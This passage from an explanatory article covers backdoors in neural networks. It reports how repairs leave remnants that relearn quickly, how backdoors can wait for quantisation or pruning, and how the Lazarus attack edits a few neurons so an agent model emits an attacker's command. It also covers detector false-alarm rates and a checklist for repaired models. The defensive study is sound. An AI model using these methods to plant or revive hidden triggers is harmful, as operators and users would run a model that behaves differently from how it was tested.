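When repaired weights were mixed with backdoored ones, the attack success rate for most repairs rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For a repair that used the real trigger, the rate stayed at or below about 2% until backdoored weights made up roughly 80%. Most repairs had left the network too close to the backdoored one.

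The proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, calculates each training step at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, which pushes the network further away from them. It uses reconstructed triggers instead of the real one. In the same tests, the attack success rate was 2.24% after this repair and 4.55% after the extra training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%.

Later studies found the same weakness elsewhere. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, a different team from the one behind sharpness-aware fine-tuning, report in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) that attack success rose above 80% in most cases after three leading repairs. They add that Path-Aware Minimization is limited by how well it can reconstruct triggers, and that methods that remove parameters work poorly when clean and backdoor features are entangled.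 *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate after pruning in a model that handles both pictures and text.

Fu and Gao trained the repaired adapters on only five poisoned examples. After one pass, most had attack success rates between 91.7% and 100%. The clean base model was at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two. Without that comparison, a tester who trained for two passes would have wrongly concluded that a clean model had a hidden backdoor.

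Relearning speed also depends on more than remnants of a backdoor. A model with an adapter trained on 1,000 harmless instructions reached only 41.7% after two passes, although neither it nor the base model had ever had a backdoor. The fairest comparison is therefore with a clean model that has had similar training.

A repaired model could relearn its backdoor if the company keeps fine-tuning it on data that an attacker can influence. Min and colleagues also found that small changes to pictures containing the trigger could revive backdoors while the weights stayed the same. These changes raised the attack success rate of repaired networks by about 66 percentage points on average, but hardly affected clean networks.

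### Backdoors that wait for compression

Operators often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning can also make a model smaller. An attacker can prepare a backdoor that stays inactive until the model is quantised or pruned. In the three-neuron network, backdoor weights of 14.9 would do nothing, but rounding them to 16 in a coarser number format would activate the backdoor.

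At the CVPR conference in 2026, Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, presented a repair for both ordinary and compression-activated backdoors in image classifiers. It has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the network to get clean pictures wrong, and take the class it then favours as the attacker's class c.
2. Fine-tune the original on clean pictures of the other classes until c scores well below the best of the other classes.
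3. Prune the inputs to the final layer whose weights to c changed most, then fine-tune briefly to restore accuracy on class c.

The main penalty in the second step is

max(0, z_c − max over j ≠ c of z_j + m)

where z_j is the score for class j and m is the required margin, usually 3. The idea is that the trigger then has to raise the score for c much further to change the answer.

One test network had 90.93% clean accuracy and a 0.40% attack success rate before compression, so it would have passed an ordinary test. Pruning half of it lowered accuracy to 81.74% and raised the attack success rate to 99.99%. When Yang and colleagues applied their repair before pruning, accuracy was 84.08% and the attack success rate was 1.54%. With fine-pruning as the repair instead, the attack success rate was 83.01%. Against two backdoors that quantisation activates, Yang and colleagues' repair left attack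 success rates below 0.5%.

The margin doesn't always disable the backdoor. In the three-neuron network with backdoor weights of 20, T already scores 15 below F on a clean F picture, so a margin of 3 would change nothing. Disabling that backdoor would require a margin above 20. The method also assumes that the attacker chose one class, and a language model that writes free text has no obvious equivalent of a class.

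### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that a backdoor in a language model can be highly separable. Their attack, Lazarus, edits fewer than ten dormant neurons. In one 8-billion-parameter agent model, it edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last MLP layer. The model then produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it.

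Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the edit. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), a larger model completed 42.05% of the agent tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark after the edit, compared with 46.59% before. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

The common explanation for why backdoors are hard to remove doesn't fit this case, because the original model hardly used these neurons. An operator who found them could probably switch them off with little effect on the model's normal behaviour. However, the researchers chose where to put the backdoor, so the result shows only that a backdoor can be separate from normal behaviour. It doesn't show that poisoned training data usually produces a backdoor of this kind.

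The same structure makes the edit easier to detect, because fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while this edit changes a few by a lot. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such anomalies. Without a clean copy for comparison, detectors that an agent built flagged 91.4% of edited models, but they also flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

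Those false alarms matter because edited models are presumably rare. If a share p of models is edited, the share of flagged models that are really edited is

0.914p / (0.914p + 0.097(1 − p))

Suppose one model in 1,000 is edited and someone scans 100,000 models. The detector flags about 91 of the 100 edited models and about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 0.93% of the flagged models are edited. Among the models it doesn't flag, about one in 10,500 is edited.

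The company whose agent ran an unexplained command has more reason to be suspicious. If it estimates a 10% chance of such an edit before the scan, a flag raises the estimate to 51%.

Repairing every flagged model would mostly harm clean ones. Xu and colleagues give the expected loss of accuracy as

(1 − p) × loss in a clean model + p × loss in a backdoored model

I-BAU, one of the retraining methods tested on image classifiers, lowered the accuracy of clean networks by 5.70 points and of backdoored ones by 3.85. If 0.93% of flagged models are backdoored and all flagged models are edited, the average loss would be 5.68 points, almost all of it in models with nothing to repair. Language models may lose more or less, but a second check that takes little compute should clearly come before any repair that changes the weights.

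The best second check is to compare the model's weights with the originals. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. The comparison is harder when the model has also been legitimately fine-tuned. *Malice in Agentland* tested one such method, *Watch the Weights*, which caught every malicious case but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on one benchmark and all of them on the other.

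### Checks before a repaired model returns to service

An operator can't rule out every backdoor, but a repaired model should at least pass these checks:

- **Triggers.** Test the known trigger, variants of it and any triggers that a search reconstructs, with hundreds of prompts instead of a dozen. The model should also give the right answer to triggered prompts.
- **Normal ability.** Have the model write full answers and complete whole tasks, because multiple-choice tests can miss serious damage. If a clean model of the same kind is available, give it the same repair to see how much ability the repair costs by itself.
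- **Relearning.** If the trigger is known, train an isolated copy briefly on a few poisoned examples, and do the same with a clean model. If the repaired copy learns the backdoor much faster, the repair probably left part of it behind.
- **The version in use.** Repeat the tests after compression and after every update, on the exact files that the company will run.
- **A trusted copy.** Compare the repaired weights with a copy whose origin and hash the operator has checked. Every difference should come from known fine-tuning or from the repair itself.
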